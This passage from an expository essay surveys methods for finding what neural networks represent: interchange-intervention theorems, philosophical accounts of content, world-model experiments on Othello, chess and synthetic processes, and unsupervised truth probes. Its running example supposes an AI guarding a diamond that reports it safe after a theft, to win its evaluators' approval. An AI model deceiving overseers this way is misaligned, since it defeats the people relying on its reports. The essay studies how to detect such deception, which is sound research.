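- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so without any intervention it gives the right answers.

Under these assumptions, for *any* algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map with which the network passes every interchange intervention. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on actual inputs, the kind researchers normally use.

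The proof constructs such a map. Consider a single layer with two coordinates, the first assigned to the left-pair variable. For each activation that an input can produce, φ sets every coordinate to a code number unique to that activation. Suppose A A B C gets (1, 1) and D E F F gets (2, 2). Either coordinate alone now identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. Copying the first coordinate from D E F F to A A B C gives (2, 1), which no input produces on its own, so the map can send (2, 1) back to any unused activation. The algorithm's answer here is "yes", so we choose an activation from which the later layers output "yes". The third assumption guarantees that one exists. There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many combinations, so we never run out. Repeating this for every combination, layer by layer, gives a map for which the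 output always matches the algorithm's answer.

The choice of φ supplies the whole algorithm, since φ has to encode the right answer for every possible swap. The network only has to distinguish its inputs and be able to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is extreme overfitting. They also accept that the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

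### Identity, linear and non-linear maps in practice

They tested how much of this happens with maps that researchers can train, and compared three kinds. Identity maps leave the neurons as they are, and the researchers search for the best ones to swap. Linear maps rotate or reflect the activation space. For non-linear maps, they used a reversible neural network.

The small network tested on the matching task had three hidden layers and answered almost perfectly. Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that stores both pair results fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network stores them. That evidence disappeared with non-linear maps, which were close to perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network whose weights still had their random starting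 values.

All three kinds of map failed on an algorithm that stores the first item and computes the answer from it in a single step. They scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, the non-linear map fitted over 99% of those 1,000. They conclude that a perfect map probably exists but is too complicated for their reversible network to express.

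They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Ann". The algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order Ann–Ben–Ann or Ann–Ben–Ben, and the algorithm uses it to choose the name that appears only once. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear maps nonetheless aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models, and the alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, but the accuracy score counts only runs with an intervention, and in those runs the map can steer a network towards answers it wouldn't reach by itself.

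A change in the test data removed some of these false positives. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested only on names that were not in the training data, they found no map that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear alignment stayed perfect and linear alignment remained reasonably high. Testing on new names can therefore distinguish a map that has memorised its answers from one that relies on something the network has learned. Passing this test is weaker evidence about which algorithm the network uses, because several algorithms might pass it.

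### Restricting the relations or the maps

Newman's argument works because any set of pairs counts as a relation, so the obvious remedy is to count only some sets. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that some properties are more natural than others, and that when a word's use fits several candidates, the word refers to the more natural one. *Further north* would then be a better candidate than an arbitrary list of pairs. This doesn't help with the three cities, since all six relations in the table are natural enough. It helps a great deal with 20 cities, because even if there were a thousand natural ways to order them, the chance that a random order would match one is below one in a million billion.

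Naturalness helps less with the rival interpretations that matter most. *Further north* and *further north according to most atlases* agree on all 20 cities. Lewis would favour the first because it is simpler, but training won't necessarily do the same. A model trained to predict text predicts better by tracking what people write than by tracking what is true, and the two relations could give different answers about cities that most atlases get wrong.

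Researchers who study networks more often restrict the map, usually to linear functions. With only three states, this restriction also rules nothing out. Unless the states' activations lie on a line, for any three numbers some weighted sum of the activations assigns those numbers to the states, so each row of the table has a linear map. When there are many more cities than dimensions, most assignments have no linear map, so finding one is more informative. In Pythia, linear maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their alignment roughly followed the model's performance during training. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined to conclude that the model represents the variable linearly, but say they can't give an argument for this intuition.

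Allowing only linear maps also excludes real features that a network stores in another form. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend linear maps only when there is reason to think the feature is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to balance the two.

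### Requiring that the system use the correspondence

Philosophers who think representations work somewhat like maps propose a different solution. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), holds that a structural correspondence helps fix content only if the system exploits it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this requirement to language models and splits it into two conditions.

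The system must be causally sensitive to the internal relation. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might happen to match the order of some cities, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. Language models seem to be sensitive to some relations between activations. Williams describes an experiment in which adding a vector taken from the step between "Poland" and "Warsaw" made a model answer "Beijing" instead of "China". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases.

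The match with the outside structure must also help explain why the system succeeds. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

In the example of the three cities, suppose the network enters s₁, s₂ or s₃ when a user mentions Rome, Paris or Oslo. When asked which of two cities is further north, it names the one with the larger number. If we swap the numbers for Paris and Oslo, it wrongly says that Paris is further north. Its success depends on the numbers matching latitude, not population, so we can rule out every row of the table except the first. The interpretation *colder* also fits the order of these cities, but we can test it with Bergen, which is further north than Moscow but warmer.

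This remedy depends on knowing what counts as success. Williams imagines that the capital of Poland moves to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that keeps answering "Warsaw" is now failing if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeding if its task is to predict what people write. Following Shea, Williams decides which task the system has by asking which outcomes shaped its behaviour in the past. The first stage of training rewards predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. Later training often rewards answers that human raters prefer, and Williams argues that a model trained this way can have the task of answering truthfully, because raters favour answers for being accurate.

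That argument is weakest when raters can be fooled, which is when a developer most needs it. Raters who mistake a fake diamond for the real one reward "The diamond is safe", so their approval, rather than accuracy, shaped the system's behaviour. By Shea's own method, we would then have at least as much reason to think the representation the system exploits is an evaluation simulator as to think it is a truth-tracking state.

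A model could still represent the facts as a step towards some other goal. Williams gives the example of a model imitating someone who is bad at geography, which might start from the real capitals and then move away from the right answer. To find out whether a model exploits its match with the world or with the statistics of language, he proposes adjusting its internal geometry to fit each more closely and comparing how much each adjustment improves its performance. The two structures differ in places. For instance, writers may well mention Sydney alongside Australia more often than they mention Canberra. Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment in 2023. They pushed a model's activations for a city away from those that corresponded to its true coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test the match with word statistics, so their result doesn't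 show which match the model exploits.

### Causal history and linguistic community

Externalists about content hold that what a system represents depends at least partly on facts outside it. Putnam pointed out in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which other people could tell the difference. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever extend this approach to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that what an AI system's states and outputs are about depends largely on external facts, such as its history and its relations to the people who build and use it.

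For the three cities, history determines which state represents which city. If s₃ developed in response to texts containing "Oslo", written by people who were referring to Oslo, then s₃ is about Oslo whatever its number is. Fixing the cities rules out every row of the table except the first, but *colder* still fits that row as well as *further north* does. Putnam's answer to such proposals was that a theory of reference is just more theory. If we add the sentence "A name refers to whatever caused people to use it", we can use a permutation to reinterpret "caused" along with everything else. Lewis objected that this misses the point, because the proposal is that the causal connection itself fixes reference, and the connection only has to exist to do that.

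A causal connection can still leave more than one candidate for what a state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a version of this difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs normally cause a certain state in an animal, and a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents *dog or horse in poor light*, and the animal is never wrong. To count the horse as an error, we need a reason to exclude it from the content. One influential reason is that the state's evolved function is to respond to dogs. The same problem arises in AI when a real diamond and a good fake can both cause the same state.

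Making what a state represents depend on its history also has a drawback. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to create an exact copy of a person. On many historical accounts, this Swampman's states are about nothing, since they have no past. Landau and Keren describe Shea's softer position, on which the copy's states would begin to have content as it learned from its surroundings. Either way, two networks with identical weights could differ in what their states represent, and structural checks couldn't detect the difference because both networks would give the same results.

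The history that connects "diamond" to diamonds also does not show what the system takes to be true, because that history is the same for "The diamond is in the vault" and "The diamond is not in the vault".

### Reading content from relations alone

Some researchers think that structure can determine more about what is represented than Newman allowed. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether a neuron's relations to other neurons are enough to identify what it represents. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit. He then shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one represented.

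Lässig compared the incoming weights of every pair of output neurons to get a ten-by-ten table of similarities. He averaged the tables of five reference networks whose neurons he had already labelled. For each test network, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten neurons and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference. This identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38% of neurons correctly, compared with 10% by chance, although both kinds of network recognised digits almost equally well.

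Degrees of similarity narrow down what is represented much more than a bare order does. Rome and Paris are about 1,100 kilometres apart, Paris and Oslo 1,300, and Rome and Oslo 2,000. If the distances between three internal states have the same proportions, only one of the six ways to assign the states to the cities preserves them. With two states there is only one distance, so swapping the states changes nothing. Lässig likewise found that his method did no better than chance with two output neurons, and that its advantage over chance grew as he added more.

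The method avoids Newman's objection by fixing the relation in advance and comparing it with networks whose contents are already known. Lässig answers the charge that he relies on an outside decoder by arguing that his methods discover structure rather than impose it. As evidence, he reports that the matching also works between networks of different shapes, and that a classifier could tell with 99.8% accuracy, from the output weights, whether a dropout-trained network had learned digits or items of clothing. But that classifier also learned from examples whose origin he knew.

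Suppose we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way before training. Lässig's networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so the shuffle would only change which input weight goes with which pixel. The similarities between output neurons would keep the same pattern. The method would therefore still label a neuron "3", even though the neuron responded to scattered dots that nobody would recognise as a 3. The similarities identify the class that relates to the other nine as 3 relates to the other digits. We need to know about the images to say that this class is the 3s.

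Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, answer Newman directly. They compared language models' activations for words with brain scans of people reading or hearing the same words. Using about 950 paired data points, they fitted a linear map from the scans to the activations and tested it on words they had left out. In the best cases, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Larger models generally matched the scans better.

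They argue that Newman's objection applies only to someone who claims that *some* relation matches. Their own claim specifies the relation on each side, namely which words are nearest neighbours, and Newman himself had suggested using the same relation on both sides to avoid the objection. They add an idea they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations.

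Their reply answers the charge of triviality, since an arbitrary match wouldn't carry over to new words. But the researchers could make the 950 pairs only because they knew which word each person was reading or hearing when the scanner recorded each response. They also assume that the brain responses reflect what the words mean, so the content they attribute to the model comes from content they already attribute to people. And the experiment concerns only words, so a model and a reader could arrange "bridge" and "closed" in the same way and still disagree about whether the bridge is closed.

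The same problem affects comparisons between AI models. In their 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed that large models trained on different kinds of data develop increasingly similar representations because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren object that similar geometry doesn't establish what the models represent, since models trained on large datasets might just develop similar useful structures. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the reported similarities disappeared once the researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow. Models trained on the same human writing could also share its mistakes, so their agreement would be poor evidence on a question that most writers get wrong.

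### Coherence as part of having beliefs

Interpretationists, among them Davidson and Daniel Dennett, would object to treating a belief as an inner item whose content we have to discover. They think a system has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation attributes to it, and an interpretation is good if it makes sense of what the system says and does. Davidson held that we can't make sense of anyone without treating them as largely consistent and mostly right, which he called the principle of charity. On this view, coherence is part of what it is to have beliefs, so a system that violated the laws of logic everywhere would have no beliefs for a probe to find.

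This gives coherence checks a clear purpose, since a system that passes them meets one condition for having beliefs at all. It also makes Putnam's argument less alarming. Davidson accepted that different schemes of reference could fit a speaker equally well, and compared choosing between them to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. He thought nothing important was missing as long as whole sentences kept their truth conditions.

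The account helps much less with a particular belief. Suppose the system guarding the diamond reports that all is well after a theft. We could interpret it as believing the diamond is safe and wanting to protect it, or as believing the diamond is gone and wanting its human evaluators to approve. Both interpretations are consistent and fit everything the system has done so far. Charity may even lead a developer to the wrong one. If the camera has fooled her, she thinks the diamond is safe, so the more charitable interpretation to her is that the system believes this too.

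An ideal interpreter would know that the diamond was gone and what information had reached the system, and would consider how the system would act in other situations. If it would search for the diamond when nobody was watching the camera, that would support the second interpretation. The developer can try to create some of those situations, but then the new behaviour decides between the two interpretations, both of which were coherent before she looked. If no possible behaviour favoured either one, many interpretationists would conclude that there is no fact about which of the two beliefs the system has.

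## Models trained on worlds whose structure is known

Nobody can look up what the states of the system guarding the diamond represent. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the rules of a small world themselves, such as a board game or a machine that emits letters, and training a network only on sequences it produces. Because they know the world's true state at every step, they can compare that state with the network's activations, or check the network's outputs against the rules. These experiments show which structures training produces, whereas the arguments so far concern which structures could fit a set of facts.

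### Belief states in a three-state process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, then emits the letter A, B or C. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85 and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C. The transformer sees only the letters and learns to predict the next one.

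An ideal predictor would keep track of how likely each hidden state is. If η is the row of three probabilities before a letter x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new row:

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the three numbers in ηT^(x). Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

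Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. The update gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, we first allow for the hidden move. The process is now in state 1 with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and in each of the other states with probability 0.11375. We then multiply each number by the chance that its state emits B:

- state 1: 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579
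- state 2: 0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.0967
- state 3: 0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.0085

These sum to about 0.163, and dividing by the sum gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Reversing the order of the letters would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), so the predictor must account for the order of the letters as well as the number of each.

We can draw each row of probabilities as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and further letters produce copies within copies, so the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that the transformer's activations would contain this pattern, which they call belief state geometry. "Belief" here is a technical term for a probability distribution over hidden states.

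For every possible input, they recorded the final layer's residual stream, a vector a of 64 numbers, and fitted a linear map, Wa + c, from these vectors to the correct probabilities. The fitted points reproduced the fractal closely. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which input as a control, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

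Their other process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it is needed to predict the third. The trained network kept distinctions like this, which matter only for later predictions. Distances between its representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The pattern appeared only when the experimenters combined the activations of all the layers.

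Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these probabilities to make its predictions. A hand-built transformer predicts the bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require this geometry, although ordinary training produced it.

### Worlds with separate parts

Tracking every combination of states takes many dimensions when a world has several parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token at each step, from a vocabulary of 432. The transformer received no labels showing that a token had parts. Each process takes two numbers to track, so tracking all five separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, compared with 3⁵ − 1 = 242 for tracking them jointly.

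If the parts are independent, tracking them separately loses no information. When one part is in a certain state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.4, the network can, when needed, compute the probability of both as 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. A joint representation would have needed 135. Networks with 480 dimensions, enough for the joint version, also tended to track the parts separately. The five parts occupied roughly perpendicular subspaces. The dimensions of these subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions.

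The experimenters then sometimes replaced the token with a random one, which made tracking each part separately inaccurate. If one part's output looks implausible, the whole token is more likely to be random, so an observer's conclusions about one part should now depend on the others. With 20% of tokens replaced, the networks still came close to tracking the parts separately. With more noise, their representations collapsed to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded later, which Shai and colleagues interpret as a built-in preference for dividing the world into parts.

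That preference for tracking parts separately could let errors pass coherence checks. Suppose two parts are always in the same state, on or off, with equal probability. A network that treats them as independent gives each a 50% chance of being on, and so a 25% chance that the first is on and the second is off. These probabilities obey all the axioms, even though that combination never occurs. The experiments used small networks and synthetic data, so they don't show whether language models, which also have to track which properties belong to which entities, represent the world in the same way.

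### Boards that the network never sees

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the discs they trap. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer with 25 million parameters to continue lists of legal moves. The model was never given the state of the board, but the researchers could recover the contents of each square by using probes on its activations. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were enough if they were trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that these probes were over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

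The experimenters also edited the activations so that a probe would read a different disc on a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues from this causal role that the network understands the state of its small world, but adds that a model that can track a board may not be able to track the open-ended, noisy world outside. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) raises a difficulty with the edits. Ideally, an experimenter would replace the network's representation of the board at one layer and leave the later layers to compute from it, but Li and colleagues edited several layers because the network builds up the representation gradually and uses it before it is complete.

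A network may divide the board differently than a person would. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained on the steps of solving Sudoku puzzles and correctly filled in 97.5% of 150,000 new grids. It represented the groups of cells that the rules constrain instead of individual cells, and patching confirmed that the network used this representation. A researcher looking for one direction per cell, as in Othello, would have had the wrong structure in mind.

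### Different routes to the same state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test a network's outputs without looking inside it. They treat the world as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which moves are legal in each state and where each move leads.

A lift starts on the first of five floors and moves one floor at a time, up (U) or down (D). The sequences U and UUD both end on floor 2, so the same moves should be legal after each. The sequence UU ends on floor 3. Both U and D are legal from floors 2 and 3, so the next move alone can't distinguish these floors. But DD is legal from floor 3 and not from floor 2, where the second D would take the lift below the first floor. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence is legal from one but not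 the other.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two kinds of score. *Compression* checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same state. *Distinction* compares routes to different states, using the shortest continuations that separate them, which are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at the last move. The continuations of up to four moves that separate floor 3 from floor 2 in this way are DD, UDDD and DUDD. A network that allows all three after UU but rejects only two of them after U has a distinction recall of 2/3. Distinction precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. In practice, the experimenters sample continuations and count one as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

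Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The researchers also tested two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on synthetic games.

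| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always distinguished different situations, but half the time it treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after each pair of routes, the network scored 100% on compression, the measure of whether it treats such routes alike. They also drew the street maps implied by the networks' directions, which contained streets with impossible orientations and roads that would have had to pass above others.

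Such incoherence affects performance. When the experimenters replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. With half its turns replaced, the random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time. The championship Othello network fell from 100% valid games to 5% when 10% of its moves were replaced, while the synthetic-game network stayed at 97%.

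### What a network learns from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use an inductive-bias probe to test whether a network relies on the true state when it learns something new. For the lift, a researcher would toss a coin to label each floor 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences and see how it labels other sequences. If the network relies on the floor, two sequences that end on the same floor should get the same label, and sequences that end on different floors should often get different labels over many rounds with new coin tosses. The experimenters score both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect.

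Their transformer for a version of this world, a line of five positions, always predicted legal moves, but it scored only 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. On Othello, a transformer trained on game transcripts scored about the same as one with random starting weights for treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and lower for distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84).

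A likely explanation is that the networks group states by which moves are legal. In our lift, floors 2, 3 and 4 all allow both directions, so a network that only has to predict a legal next move can treat them as the same state. Every network tested gave more similar labels to different states that allowed the same moves than to states that allowed different moves. A network fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board often produced a wrong board that allowed the same moves as the true one.

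A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Researchers then fine-tuned it to predict forces and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. For one set of solar systems, the formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and other sets gave different, equally meaningless formulas. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

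*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes this failure to the way the transformer received its data. The earlier experiment had cut each coordinate into about 7,000 bins, and the transformer started training with no information about which bins were close together. When the researchers built in spatial smoothness and stability and limited the input to the most recent positions, the network learned a Newtonian model, based on forces. With a longer history, it learned a Keplerian one, based on the geometry of whole orbits. Kepler's ellipses are a real structure in the data too, so failing a test for forces doesn't show that a network has learned no structure. The test also measures what a network learns easily from new examples, so it may miss information in the network's activations.

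### Searching for a violation

All of these tests use randomly chosen inputs, except for a few of the replaced moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) instead search for inputs that make a chess network fail. They call a network *sound* if it replies with a legal move to every legal sequence of moves after which one is available, so a single illegal reply to such a sequence disproves soundness.

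The researchers trained 24 networks on different collections of games and with different objectives, and none was sound. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. The strongest adversary played white and chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Starting from 1,000 openings, it forced an illegal move at least 97% of the time against every network trained on random games.

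A network trained to predict the next token in 16 million human games seemed much more robust. This adversary succeeded against it a little under 40% of the time when games began with openings from the network's training data, but 86% of the time when they began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the network seemed robust in the first test because it tends to steer play back towards familiar positions. Many of the networks also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data, although the rules for moving a piece don't depend on the length of the game.

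The networks often broke the rules while their activations still contained the correct position. Another adversary chose moves to confuse a board probe. For next-token networks trained on the three largest collections, more than 80% of the illegal moves it provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little causal role in most of their networks.

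That seems to conflict with the Othello edits and with *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), in which editing a chess network's representation of the pieces changed its moves as expected. The findings may be compatible, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and a network could use the board in earlier layers without using the copy that remains in the last. Even so, a researcher who relied on their probe would have thought the network was using a correct board when it was about to make an illegal move.

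### Consequences that nobody stated

A network may learn every fact in its training data without learning what those facts imply together. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built worlds of 1,024 states in which actions lead from one state to another and obey a rule. In the composition world, action C always leads to the same state as A followed by B, much as "grandparent" means the parent of a parent. The researchers trained a network without giving it the rule, left out a tenth of the C transitions, and tested whether it could infer them.

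Transformers were trained on the same two-step paths in two ways. In next-state training, the network receives the start state, the first action, the middle state and the second action, and predicts the final state. Compositional training leaves the middle state out of the input, so the network has to combine the two actions itself. Both kinds of network learned the transitions in their training data perfectly. On transitions missing from that data, the networks with next-state training scored 0% and those with compositional training scored 92%.

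Some of that success came from a shortcut. Suppose C is equivalent to A followed by B, and the missing fact is where C leads from state 7. If training includes the path A then B from state 7, the network can learn where that path ends and only has to apply the equivalence. When the experimenters removed these paths, the network had to combine A from state 7 with B from the middle state, which it had seen only on other paths. Accuracy fell to 50%, still far above the 0% for next-state training.

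Across several kinds of world and network, 64% of the wrong answers after next-state training were the place a different action would have led to from the same state. Making the networks larger or training them for longer didn't help, although even the largest had only about ten million parameters. Compositional training never worked when the rule was that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start. In a world where the order of two actions didn't matter, its accuracy was 95% for facts that followed directly from the training data, 49% for facts that required inferring another missing fact first, and 15% for facts one inference further away. Training on four-step paths raised the second figure from 49% to 95%.

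### Local accuracy and the choice of inputs

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that always predicts exactly which next moves are legal has recovered the whole automaton. A sequence is legal if each of its moves is, so a network that gets every move right also gets every sequence right. But a network that is nearly always right about the next move may be far from recovering the automaton. In their example, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. A model that ignores the board and chooses columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of states, because columns are rarely full, but it can't distinguish any two boards.

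Next-token training penalises such a model only in the rare states where a gap in its knowledge affects its predictions. Training put even less pressure on the next-state networks in the composition world to combine facts, because they could fit the training data by storing each transition separately.

The results also depend on which inputs the researchers try. Mess3 produces only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ten-letter sequences, while training drew tens of millions, so most of the test inputs had already appeared in training. A taxi or chess network is trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Shortest routes and championship games leave out the odd situations that follow a wrong turn or a bad move, and networks trained on them did much worse after moves were replaced than networks trained on random walks or synthetic games. An adversary widens the gap by choosing situations where the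 network fails.

### Who supplies the labels

In each of these experiments, the researchers know in advance what the network's states should represent. When Shai and colleagues fitted their linear map, they labelled every activation with the correct probabilities for the three hidden states. They couldn't have got those labels from the fractal's shape. Mess3's three states differ only in the letter each produces most often, so the fractal looks the same under all six arrangements of the triangle's corners. We need to know which inputs contained many As to tell which corner stands for state 1. As with the three cities, allowing only linear maps doesn't rule out any of the six arrangements.

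Othello has a similar symmetry. Reflecting the board across either diagonal leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. Renaming the squares to match the reflected board would therefore turn a training set of random legal games into an equally typical one. The researcher can say which square a direction represents because she knows which square each move token names. She also has to know the rules, because the list of moves alone doesn't determine which board a probe should find. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers on several versions of the game, in which the same list of moves can produce different boards.

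A researcher can't obtain such labels for an open question about the real world. Even in artificial worlds, computing the ideal beliefs soon becomes impractical as the worlds get larger. Shai and colleagues note that finding separate parts without knowing them in advance will require new tools.

In these experiments, "belief" means what an ideal observer of the letters would conclude. After the letters A and B, for example, that observer gives state 3 a probability of about 5%, even if the process is in state 3. The network sees the same letters as the observer, so even with known labels, these experiments can't distinguish a feature for what the network takes to be true from an evaluation simulator.

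## Probes found by consistency alone

The CCS loss can't distinguish the truth from any other yes–no feature. Experiments since 2022 suggest that training on a real model often finds the most prominent such feature, the one along which the activations vary most. Whether that feature is the truth depends on the model and on how the researcher words the questions.

### Answers without labels

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, including T5, GPT-J and UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. Their ten datasets included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. They compared the probe's answers with the model's own, after correcting for the model's tendency to favour one of the two options. They excluded one model, T0, from the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, average accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2%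 for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels.

Most of that 4-point gain came from T5, whose own answers CCS beat by 12.7 points. Without T5, the average gain would be about 1.9 points, and CCS did 2.2 points worse than RoBERTa's own answers. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers. A probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, so it had probably found something more general than a feature of reviews.

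To see whether CCS could recover knowledge that a model wasn't expressing, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. A model that imitates its context should then give more wrong answers, even if it represents the right ones. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was copying mistakes. CCS was also robust only when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the question. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

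### Random words and Alice's opinion

A year later, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts to see whether the probes would find those instead. They used T5 and a version of it trained to follow instructions, as well as Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With each method, they fitted 50 probes from different random starting points. For comparison, they used two methods that have no consistency requirement. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

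In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. All the methods identified the sentiment well in Chinchilla before these words were added, but accuracy then fell to 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and some of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Other CCS probes, which differed from these only in their starting values, found neither feature. A probe trained with labels could still identify the sentiment, so Chinchilla was still representing it.

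The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their output depended little on the review itself. In the instruction-trained model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could have got the same results without tracking an opinion, by detecting whether the last word of the prompt matched the word Alice had used.

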